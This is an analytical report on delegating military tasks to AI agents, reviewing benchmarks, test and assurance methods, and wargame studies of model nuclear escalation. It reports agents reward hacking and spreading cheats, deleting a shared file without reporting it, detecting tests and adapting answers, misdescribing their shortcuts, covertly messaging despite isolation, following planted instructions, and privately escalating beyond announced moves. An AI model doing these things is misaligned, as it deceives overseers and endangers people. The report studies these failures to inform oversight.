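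Davidovic rejects a ban as unrealistic because armed forces are already building and buying these agents, and other industries use them for similar work. She wants governments to stop treating human approval as a central safeguard where it can't work, and calls nominal sign-off "window-dressing". She instead proposes new ways of testing agents together with their users, controls that don't rely on a language model to interpret them, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. But a single force can keep a task from an agent without a worldwide ban, so her argument still matters to the officer deciding whether to assign the task.

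### The case for delegation

Scale AI builds agents for the Pentagon, so its paper is partly a sales document, but it also explains clearly why commanders want them. It describes a carrier group in a crowded strait at night. Tankers broadcast out-of-date positions, fishing boats run dark, hostile drones fly low over the water and intercepted messages hint at a missile launch inland. With alerts on every console, the crew could miss the one threat that matters. Agents don't get tired, and they can compare all the feeds at once and turn a camera or radar towards a suspicious contact while the crew still has time to defend the ship.

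According to Scale AI, planning for a whole theatre of war can take up to two years and small changes to a plan can take months, so large parts of it may be useless once the enemy moves. The company also expects China to use AI to reduce the time American commanders have to decide. It argues that waiting for a human to approve every action would then stall the force, so commanders should supervise from "on the loop". It adds that systems cut off by jamming may sometimes have to act alone for long periods. Project Ploughshares quotes a bolder claim by the company's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, who wrote in 2025 that agents could take a force from first strike to victory before a less advanced enemy realised what was happening.

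There is also a moral argument for delegation. People make fatal mistakes too, especially when exhausted. If an agent would pick the right truck more often than a tired staff, leaving the job with the staff would lead to more deaths.

The best public evidence that software might make fewer errors comes from US Air Force experiments called DASH, which tested planning tools on short problems. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, AI tools produced ten plans of attack in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the AI plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as the humans. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. No staff could compare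 about 300 options per problem at that pace, so more software would have to choose among them, which would bring back the filtering that worries Davidovic.

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported for the Air Force that in the third experiment, in September 2025, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans. The humans took about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work. The organisers deliberately put the humans under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems, and one participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The humans forgot parts of the briefing, which ran to about 20 pages, while the company with the best tool had cleaned up all the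 data and rewritten the briefing so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The headline figures also compare the best of several tools with typical human performance. They are good evidence for giving a staff a fast planning tool when the problem is well defined and the data is clean, but they offer little support for leaving an agent unsupervised for three days with contradictory reports.

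In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes putting agents under commanders as subordinates. Because an agent can't answer for its actions as a soldier can, the commander would bear all the risk. But Nichols wants units to qualify agents one task at a time, since their abilities are so uneven. In test data from the evaluator METR, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet it twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who had watched the robotics test would have had no reason to expect the failures.

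Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, accept AI help but reject agents as the main drivers of command and control. They argue that commanders are valuable partly because they can change the pace of events, and that a record of which data led to a recommendation doesn't show why acting on the recommendation was right. A fast adversary is a good reason to speed up only those tasks where a delay would do more harm than a mistake, such as spotting a missile.

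### Whether current models are good enough

The US Army War College tried Scale AI's planning assistant, Donovan, in a week-long classified war game in late May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) reported in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that Donovan guessed unit movement times from its data instead of calculating them. It also lacked geographical reasoning, which made its movement tables even less reliable, and it could not recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. The programme that funded Donovan paid for licences but not for further development, so these faults remained.

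Wilcox and Metcalf concluded that if a model can't do these jobs reliably one at a time, an agent should not do long strings of them alone. They also saw how the tool affected its users. In a July 2025 game, Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced a plan that ignored limits on resources. The team took half an hour to realise this, and even then one player replied, "The machine said it was okay." In another exercise that month, students drafted a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

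The best new model answers geography questions very well when given exact coordinates, but most models still struggle. *Mind the Spatial Gap* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on distances, directions and layouts in six cities. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 96% of open questions correctly when given coordinates, but only 61% when given a picture of the same map. Six of the nine models got fewer than two-thirds of the questions right even with coordinates. Questions that needed a measurement, such as a distance, were the hardest, with an average score of 39% across the nine models. Battlefields are harder than city streets because reports conflict and bridges get destroyed, but the results still support giving an agent coordinates and a route calculator rather than relying on it to read a scanned map.

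Agents still have trouble using memory over long periods. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked models about long series of past conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave it the right memories, but 70% when it had to choose what to store and look up. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents acting on an old fact even with the updated one in front of them, a fault that better retrieval would not fix. In a test described in *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models running a simulated vending-machine business made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. Each of these faults could affect an agent that watches a strait for 72 hours.

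The test closest to real staff work is Scale AI's own. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them contradictory. The models had to write a mission analysis, in which a staff works out the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Experts wrote 1,257 items for grading the analyses, and the best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document but 33% for judgments that a planner would have to infer. No human staff took the test, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

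About 60% of the failures were omissions. The documents for one crisis named seven partner governments, but Claude Opus 5 wrote only "willing regional partners". A staff could not plan from that phrase, yet an officer checking the brief would have no reason to question it, because it reads well and contains no error. Davidovic's prosecutor likewise had no reason to question the police officer's report, because everything in it was true.

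### Sorting tasks

Models are now good enough for some of this work and unreliable at the rest, so an officer has to judge tasks one by one. Four questions help:

- If the action turns out to be wrong, can the force undo it?
- How close is the agent's output to the use of force?
- Can someone check the output, including what the agent left out, without redoing the whole job?
- Is there time for that check before the result takes effect?

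Lack of time is the main reason to delegate a task, but it also means that nobody will catch a mistake. When a decision must be made in seconds, as with an incoming missile, a system with one fixed function is usually a better choice than an agent that reasons in language.

| Task | Undoing a mistake | Closeness to force | Checking the output | Time to check | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
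| Logistics | Usually possible, at a cost | Usually distant | Easy: software can recalculate loads and fuel | Hours or days | Plan and order routine movements within stock limits |
| Surveillance | Sensors can return, but a missed event is gone | Shapes later decisions | Hard to see what it missed | Minutes to hours | Move some sensors within agreed areas |
| Target nomination | Possible until the strike | One decision away | Feasible for listed targets, hard for discarded evidence | Minutes to days | Gather evidence on candidates that analysts choose |
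| Electronic attack | Jamming can stop at once, but its effects may last | Often part of an attack | Hard: many effects are out of sight | Seconds to minutes | Adjust jamming that a human has started |
| Strike | Impossible | Is force | Only useful before impact | Often short | Calculate routes and fuel, but not choose targets or release weapons |

Logistics is the best place to start, but logistics actions vary widely in risk. Moving spare tyres between depots is harmless, but moving ammunition up to a border or sending the last blood supplies to the wrong hospital can cause harm. The officer should therefore sort actions individually rather than by department.

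Surveillance tasks carry risk even though moving a camera hurts nobody. The agent in the strait gave up a satellite pass over a southern port, and the information that pass would have collected can't be recovered. A commander can reduce this risk by keeping a few sensors out of the agent's control and pointing them at areas the agent isn't covering. Flights close to another country's coast need a human decision, because the government there can't know that software chose the route.

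Target nomination is the hardest case, and Davidovic's argument applies most directly to it. An officer who approves a short list can't see what the agent discarded, so it would be safer for an analyst to choose a candidate and have the agent collect the evidence, look for reasons not to strike, and attach the original images and reports. Analysts should also examine a random sample of what the agent set aside. This gives up much of the speed of delegation, as its supporters will object. But if there is no time for these checks, the commander has no good way of knowing whether the target is the right one.

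A human should decide when to start an electronic attack, such as jamming a radar or radio. The operator can switch off the transmitter, but by then an aircraft may have lost its way or an ambulance its radio link, and a government whose radar is jammed may expect to be bombed next. Once jamming has started, the agent may change frequencies within a band that the human has approved.

The DASH results don't justify delegating strike decisions to an agent, because those experiments measured the quality of plans and no one fired a weapon. Better evidence could strengthen the safety case for delegation, but it would not answer the objection about responsibility.

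Tasks that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. An agent that can move sensors, gather evidence on targets and adjust jamming already covers much of the kill chain, and a mistake in one task becomes evidence in the next. The officer should judge the tasks together, by the worst outcome they could cause before a person next looks at the original evidence.

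## Testing an agent before it is fielded

Once an officer has chosen a task for an agent, someone has to show that the agent does it well enough. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network. Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence current test methods can support for such a system. They identified 240 testing practices in 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and examined what those practices assume about the system under test.

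The researchers identified eight assumptions, and agents weaken all of them. An agent can therefore pass every test that the rules require and still behave differently in service. The researchers inferred this from how agents and test methods work and did not test a fielded agent. Secret programmes may have solved some of the problems.

### The assurance case

An assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement of what must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence, gathered under test conditions, supports the claim about the system in service.

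For the agent in the strait, the claim might be that it raises a false alarm in no more than one watch in a hundred. The evidence might be 300 simulated watches without a false alarm. The argument would have to be that a simulated watch is a good guide to a real one, for instance because the agent has the same model, tools and memory in both and the simulated fishing boats behave like real ones.

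Engineers testing a missile's seeker hardly need to write down the argument connecting test evidence to a claim about performance in the field. The seeker that leaves the factory has the same parts and software as the one on the test range and, unlike an agent, it doesn't choose its own sources or keep notes. Richard and colleagues' central finding is that this argument is the weak point for agents, and can fail even when the claim is clear and the evidence genuine. A programme may then have a thick file of results that satisfies every procedure but shows little about how the agent will behave in the real strait.

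### What ordinary tests take for granted

Testers cannot try every situation, so they divide the possible situations into classes and try a few from each. This works if they can describe the system's behaviour well enough to identify the classes. Richard and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that reassigns units during an operation. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force goes into action. A tester with a class called "reassign a unit" might try the first move and assume that the second is covered, although it would expose the main force. The tester could add a class for screening units, but only after thinking of the problem, and the agent can combine units and orders in more ways than anyone will anticipate.

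An agent picks many of its own inputs, so testers are also wrong to assume that they choose them all. In a storm, for example, it may query different sensors than in calm weather, and testers who compare its work in the two conditions may not know whether a worse result came from the weather or from the choice of sensors. An adversary may also plant instructions in the text the agent retrieves, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Checking that the text has the right format would not catch them.

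The system's connections are supposed to stay fixed too. Engineers can certify an agent with a certain set of databases, tools and subagents, but once somebody connects a new drone squadron, the certificate no longer covers the system in use.

Repeated trials should be separate samples of one stable process. Testers know how to handle random variation in single answers by repeating the question. In an agent, a small difference at an early step changes the input to every later step, so two runs of the same watch can have very different outcomes.

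Test evidence normally stays valid until someone declares a change to the system, but an agent's memory changes without anyone declaring it. In the paper's example of an agent that tracks a sea area for a group of warships, the agent passes its own inferences to the next watch unlabeled among the observations, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. The software's version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a retest. The navy could freeze the memory, but it would lose the continuity it wanted the agent for.

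The objective should also stay constant. The agent in the strait may have moved its sensors north as a sensible response to new information, or because it had drifted from what the commander meant. The two look the same from outside, and testers have no agreed measure to tell them apart.

Finally, tests of the parts should predict the behaviour of the whole. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which separate subagents plan supplies, strikes and surveillance. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three assume different timelines and different positions for the same forces, and the fault appears only when the system combines them. Staff officers would often have caught it while talking to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations.

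Experiments have shown this last problem. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which attackers got unsafe outputs from a combination of two models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, built on six frontier models, that could cheat on a task to pass an automatic check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Testing the agents one at a time would have badly underestimated how often they cheated in a group.

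METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unstaged case. During a test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and together they achieved things none could have achieved alone.

The eighth assumption is that an operator can supervise the system, which depends on people as much as on software.

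### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose testers run 300 independent simulated watches and see no failures. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in no more than about 1% of runs. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives a good approximation of this upper bound. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

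A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. If each run lasts 72 hours and testers do them one after another, 300 runs take about two and a half years and 3,000 take about 25. Testers can run many copies of a simulation at once and speed it up, but they can't do either with real ships. The supplier may also replace the model before they finish.

The chance of an error also grows with the length of a run. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of 1,000 faultless steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.99% per step, it is about 90%. Raising it to 99% would require an error rate of no more than about one in 100,000 steps.

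These calculations assume that runs are independent of each other and that steps are too, and both assumptions are doubtful. Three hundred runs that share a handful of scenarios provide less evidence than 300 independent runs. If they fall into 30 groups whose members always succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have 30 results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

Within a run, each output feeds the next step. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi et al., 2026) describes how small early mistakes can cascade through the tasks that depend on them. Once the agent in the strait has written "possible preparation for minelaying" into its memory, its next twenty decisions may all rely on that note, so errors tend to cluster.

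Clustering can raise the chance of a run with no mistakes. An agent that averages one wrong step in a thousand, but makes its mistakes in batches of twenty, would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake about 95% of the time, rather than 37%. But the other 5% of runs would contain twenty mistakes that reinforce one another, which is probably worse for a commander than one stray error. The 37% could also be too high, because a success rate measured on short tasks with clean inputs may overstate how well the agent performs at hour 60, when it is working from its own long and partly mistaken notes. The 37% illustrates how fast small error rates grow, but testers have to run whole tasks to find the real figure.

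Testers also have to count recoveries, because many errors do no harm if they are corrected in time. If checks catch and repair nine out of ten errors, a step that succeeds 99.9% of the time effectively succeeds 99.99% of the time, and the chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to about 90%. Ordinary software can check a fuel calculation by repeating it. A second copy of the same model is a weaker check because it may make the same mistake. Richard and colleagues note that checks on the messages between agents can reject a garbled report, but these checks may pass a report that is well formed but wrong. Checks also cannot undo every effect of an error, such as a drone having already appeared on the other side's radar.

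### How current agents behave in tests

An agent that is able to do a job may still cheat at it. In reward hacking, a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the work it is meant to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the problem to training that rewards results, since a model can earn a high reward with an unintended solution. It warns that evaluators now have to consider loopholes in their own test tasks.

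Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

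How often an agent cheats depends on both the model and its version. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so even a routine upgrade can make old test results unreliable. Small differences between models are weaker evidence, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Even with the best score, 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on most days if a staff gave it 100 tasks a day and that rate carried over to staff work. Nobody has shown that it does. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. Faisal describes Anthropic research that gives this view some support, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a military tester would still need evidence from tasks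 that resemble the mission. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, offers a useful design that links several tool-using tasks into a chain and leaves tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step.

Asking the agent whether it followed the rules is a poor test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a study by the British government's AI Security Institute took banned shortcuts in cyber tasks without being prompted to cheat. When researchers asked about the shortcuts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. The institute used an automated monitor to read the full record of each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

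Agents can also recognise tests. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI systems misbehaving are weakening, so a model that behaves differently outside the test may be harder to catch.

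Test awareness matters more when a model is more likely to suspect it is being tested during trials than in real use, because it may then behave differently in the two settings. Testers can look for such a difference by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, then comparing both runs with records from service.

More realistic tests should help, since inconsistent data and odd responses from tools can reveal to an agent that it is being tested. But realism also brings risks. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the AI Security Institute gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. A navy that connects its test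 agent to real drones may get better evidence, but the agent may also send one towards a foreign coast.

### What testers can still claim

Richard and colleagues conclude that publicly documented test methods can't support a broad claim, such as that an agent is safe for command and control, but could support narrower claims if the methods mature. Many come from recent preprints, and nobody has validated them under command-and-control conditions.

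The most basic claim is that the agent works within a mission envelope, the stated limits on its task, place, time, tools and conditions. An envelope might allow the agent to watch one strait for up to 72 hours, in peacetime, using four named radars and two drones. Makers of self-driving cars similarly list the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Testers can then sample from the list and say how much of it they have covered. Such a list is harder to write for a military operation, because an adversary will look for conditions it leaves out.

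Testers can also judge the agent's whole course of action. An agent may issue the right warning after relying on a stale report or misusing a sensor, and a test of the warning alone would pass it. A better test checks the record of each run against rules, such as requiring the agent to consult a second source before it reports minelaying. These rules work even if the agent words its report differently every time.

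Testers often use another language model to judge long records. Richard and colleagues advise against relying on such judges for certification. The judges' verdicts can change when someone rewords the marking instructions without changing their meaning. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged increased the judges' false positives by up to 90%.

Ordinary software outside the model can enforce some limits, such as stopping a drone from crossing a line on the map without an officer's approval. These limits don't depend on the model behaving well. They probably support the strongest claim that testers can make about an agent's safety, because engineers can inspect the code and sometimes prove that it enforces the rule. But this only works for rules that someone can state exactly. Software can keep a drone 20 miles from another country's coast, but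 it has no precise test for whether a flight will alarm that country's government.

Testers can also measure how much the agent's results vary by running the same task many times with the same model, tools and starting memory, and reporting the spread along with the average. An agent that succeeds in 95% of all runs might still fail in nearly every run with fog. Later testers also need the spread as a baseline to tell a real change from chance. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

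Testers should record which version of the agent each test result covers and when the result expires. To check whether a result still holds, a force can keep a frozen copy of the tested agent and give it a sample of the inputs that the working agent receives. If their responses begin to differ by more than the usual variation, the working agent's memory is the likely cause. Testers can then remove or alter individual notes in that memory to find the one responsible.

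### Who decides, and when to test again

Testers produce data, and evaluators judge it against stated criteria. The decision to field the system normally belongs to a separate authority, usually outside the test organisation, who also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. An agent that only reads, plans and proposes may never go to senior review under Directive 3000.09, so the command that wants it should name one person to make the fielding decision and be accountable for it.

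That person may reasonably accept a risk that testers couldn't measure, for example if a war has started and the alternative is relying on exhausted staff. The written approval should then specify what remains unmeasured, who is responsible for it and when the approval ends. Some evidence only appears in service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that the authority revisits repeatedly. The authority could begin with one ship and a short watch, then widen the conditions in which the agent may operate as results come in.

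Several events should reopen the decision before the approval runs out:

- The supplier or the force changes the model, its written instructions, its tools or its control loop.
- Another agent or a partner's system joins. Testing the newcomer alone is not enough, because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", in a line that Richard and colleagues quote.
- The mission leaves the envelope, as when a tense peace becomes an armed conflict.
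- The agent's behaviour moves outside the measured range, even though nobody has changed anything.
- Someone finds a false or planted entry in its memory.

A trigger for retesting does not have to mean repeating every test. If the force replaces a map database, for example, earlier tests of the software that blocks drone flights may still be valid. Medical device regulators already let manufacturers agree a limited range of changes in advance, and armed forces could do the same for routine updates.

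It is still unclear how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest. A low threshold would force constant retests, and commanders under pressure to move fast would soon look for ways round it. If the threshold is too high, the agent's behaviour could drift a long way before it is retested. Some monitoring systems continually update their baseline for normal behaviour, which reduces false alarms but can cause them to miss a slow decline. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing these systems with a fixed reference from the original tests.

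## Testing how models behave in simulated crises

An agent can get its facts right and still make a crisis worse. The agent in the strait might correctly report three silent vessels and recommend sending minehunters. The government on the northern shore might respond by bringing up missile batteries. Before fielding the agent, an officer would want to know how readily its model recommends force and what makes it more likely to.

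Researchers test how models behave in crises by putting them in charge of countries in simulations. Their results look contradictory. In one set of games, almost every crisis reached at least the level of a nuclear strike. In a far larger set of written questions, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. Two analysts at an American weapons laboratory ran their own games and at first saw very little escalation. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each team asked the models to do.

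### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) put five off-the-shelf models in charge of invented countries in a wargame. All five escalated in some form, and it was hard to predict when. The models tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. They sometimes cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first as reasons.

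In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the researchers altered the scenario. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

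### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how models behave over many turns, when each side can build a reputation and learn from the other's moves. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. One state had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

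Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing.

The models chose from 30 options, from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They received a description of each option but not the number ranking its severity. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game.

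Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level move, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

Two different results are both 95%, and accounts often confuse them. At least one side made a nuclear signal in every game, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, and both sides did so in 95% of games. Separately, 95% of games reached what the paper calls tactical nuclear use, a category that includes every option ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of those options are threats against cities rather than strikes, so the share of games in which a side used a nuclear weapon may be lower. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack.

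| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat or higher | Reached full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The wins leave out games a model played against itself, while the percentages include both sides of those games.

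Full-scale nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another, and accidents escalated both to full-scale war. GPT-5.2 had described its strikes as "controlled" and limited to military targets. A test that recorded only outcomes would have wrongly counted both games as decisions by GPT-5.2 to start a full-scale nuclear war.

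No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made, returning all forces to their starting positions, accounted for about 7% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level moves, around the nuclear threshold. If an agent behaved like this, a commander who had seen weeks of accurate statements about its plans in calm conditions would still know little about what it would do in a crisis.

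### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side holding more territory won. Half of these twelve games ended in an outright win more than two turns before the deadline. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only 33% of its deadline games. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in deadline games. When the two models played each other, Claude won all three open-ended games and lost all three with a deadline.

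GPT-5.2 won more because it became more likely to escalate. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17% of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. In a contest over mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn, wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini forecast that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. GPT-5.2 then ordered tactical strikes, and an accident turned them into full-scale war.

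An officer who watched only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 was too timid. This is worrying because military orders usually come with deadlines. A commander may want an answer before a convoy sails or a satellite passes out of range.

But the experiment doesn't prove that deadlines caused the change, because the deadline games also had different stories. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. In one deadline scenario, players were warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told to consider all options because defeat would destroy their country. Payne acknowledges the problem, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make time pressure the better explanation. He also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in rounds of the first-strike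 scenario without an enforced deadline, but he doesn't list that scenario among those used for the nine open-ended games.

Another explanation is that a player who is behind on the last turn has nothing to lose by using a nuclear weapon, because the game ends before anyone can retaliate. A real government would still face the consequences. GPT-5.2 may have responded more to the end of the game than to the shortage of time, and an agent whose mission ends at hour 72 might not treat its deadline the same way.

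The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been spread at random across its twelve games against other models, the chance that none fell in the four open-ended games would have been about 3%. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but we can't separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story that came with it. A cleaner experiment would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

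### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios without the back-and-forth of a game, which yields far more data. Experts on the CSIS and Scale AI team wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate a crisis. The others cover arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

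Each question described a situation and asked the model to recommend one option from a short list. For escalation, the options were: do nothing more, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers expanded the 151 scenarios into 9,514 questions by varying the country making the decision and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every question five times, with the options randomly reordered each time, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

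The share of escalation answers involving a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose both no further action (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%) more often than any other model, a pattern that an average score would have hidden.

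The models also gave inconsistent answers across repeated runs. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asked DeepSeek the same question twice might therefore have received very different advice.

Part of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. The researchers set it at 1. A lower value would probably make the answers more consistent, but consistent answers aren't necessarily safe, as Gemini's record shows.

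A model's restraint in one area didn't carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the seven other models. An officer can't assume that a model that avoids nuclear threats will also be careful about actions the benchmark did not test, such as jamming a radar.

### Country names and added sentences

In otherwise identical situations, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. Seven of the eight models chose a nuclear option most often when advising North Korea.

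Jensen and colleagues caution against calling these differences bias. Pakistan has threatened to use nuclear weapons early to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser who knew its policy might reasonably recommend a nuclear threat more often. When the researchers reviewed a small sample of explanations, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But a model may also have learned a caricature of North Korea from news stories, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether a recommendation reflects knowledge or caricature.

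Added sentences had smaller effects. In one version, the crisis threatened the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no statistically significant change for the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. A sentence about survival is a mild form of pressure compared with losing territory for ten turns while a deadline approaches, so these results don't show that pressure hardly matters.

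The language of the prompt can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Coalition members who put the same question to the same model in different languages could get conflicting advice.

### Why the two results look so different

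Nuclear choices in 95% of games and in 8% to 23% of answers could reflect similar behaviour, because a game gives each player many chances to choose a nuclear option. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model has the same chance *p* of choosing a nuclear option on every turn, whatever happened before, its chance of doing so at least once in 16 turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. This is about 74% if *p* is 8%, and about 98% if *p* is 23%. Two such players would make 32 choices, so even the 8% rate would produce at least one nuclear choice in about 93% of games.

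This is only an illustration, because it treats a multiple-choice question and a turn in a game as comparable and assumes that turns are independent. If a model's nuclear answers all came from a few kinds of crisis in which it always chose a nuclear option, repeating a different kind of crisis would not raise the chance of a nuclear choice. In a real game, one side's threat might also provoke the next threat.

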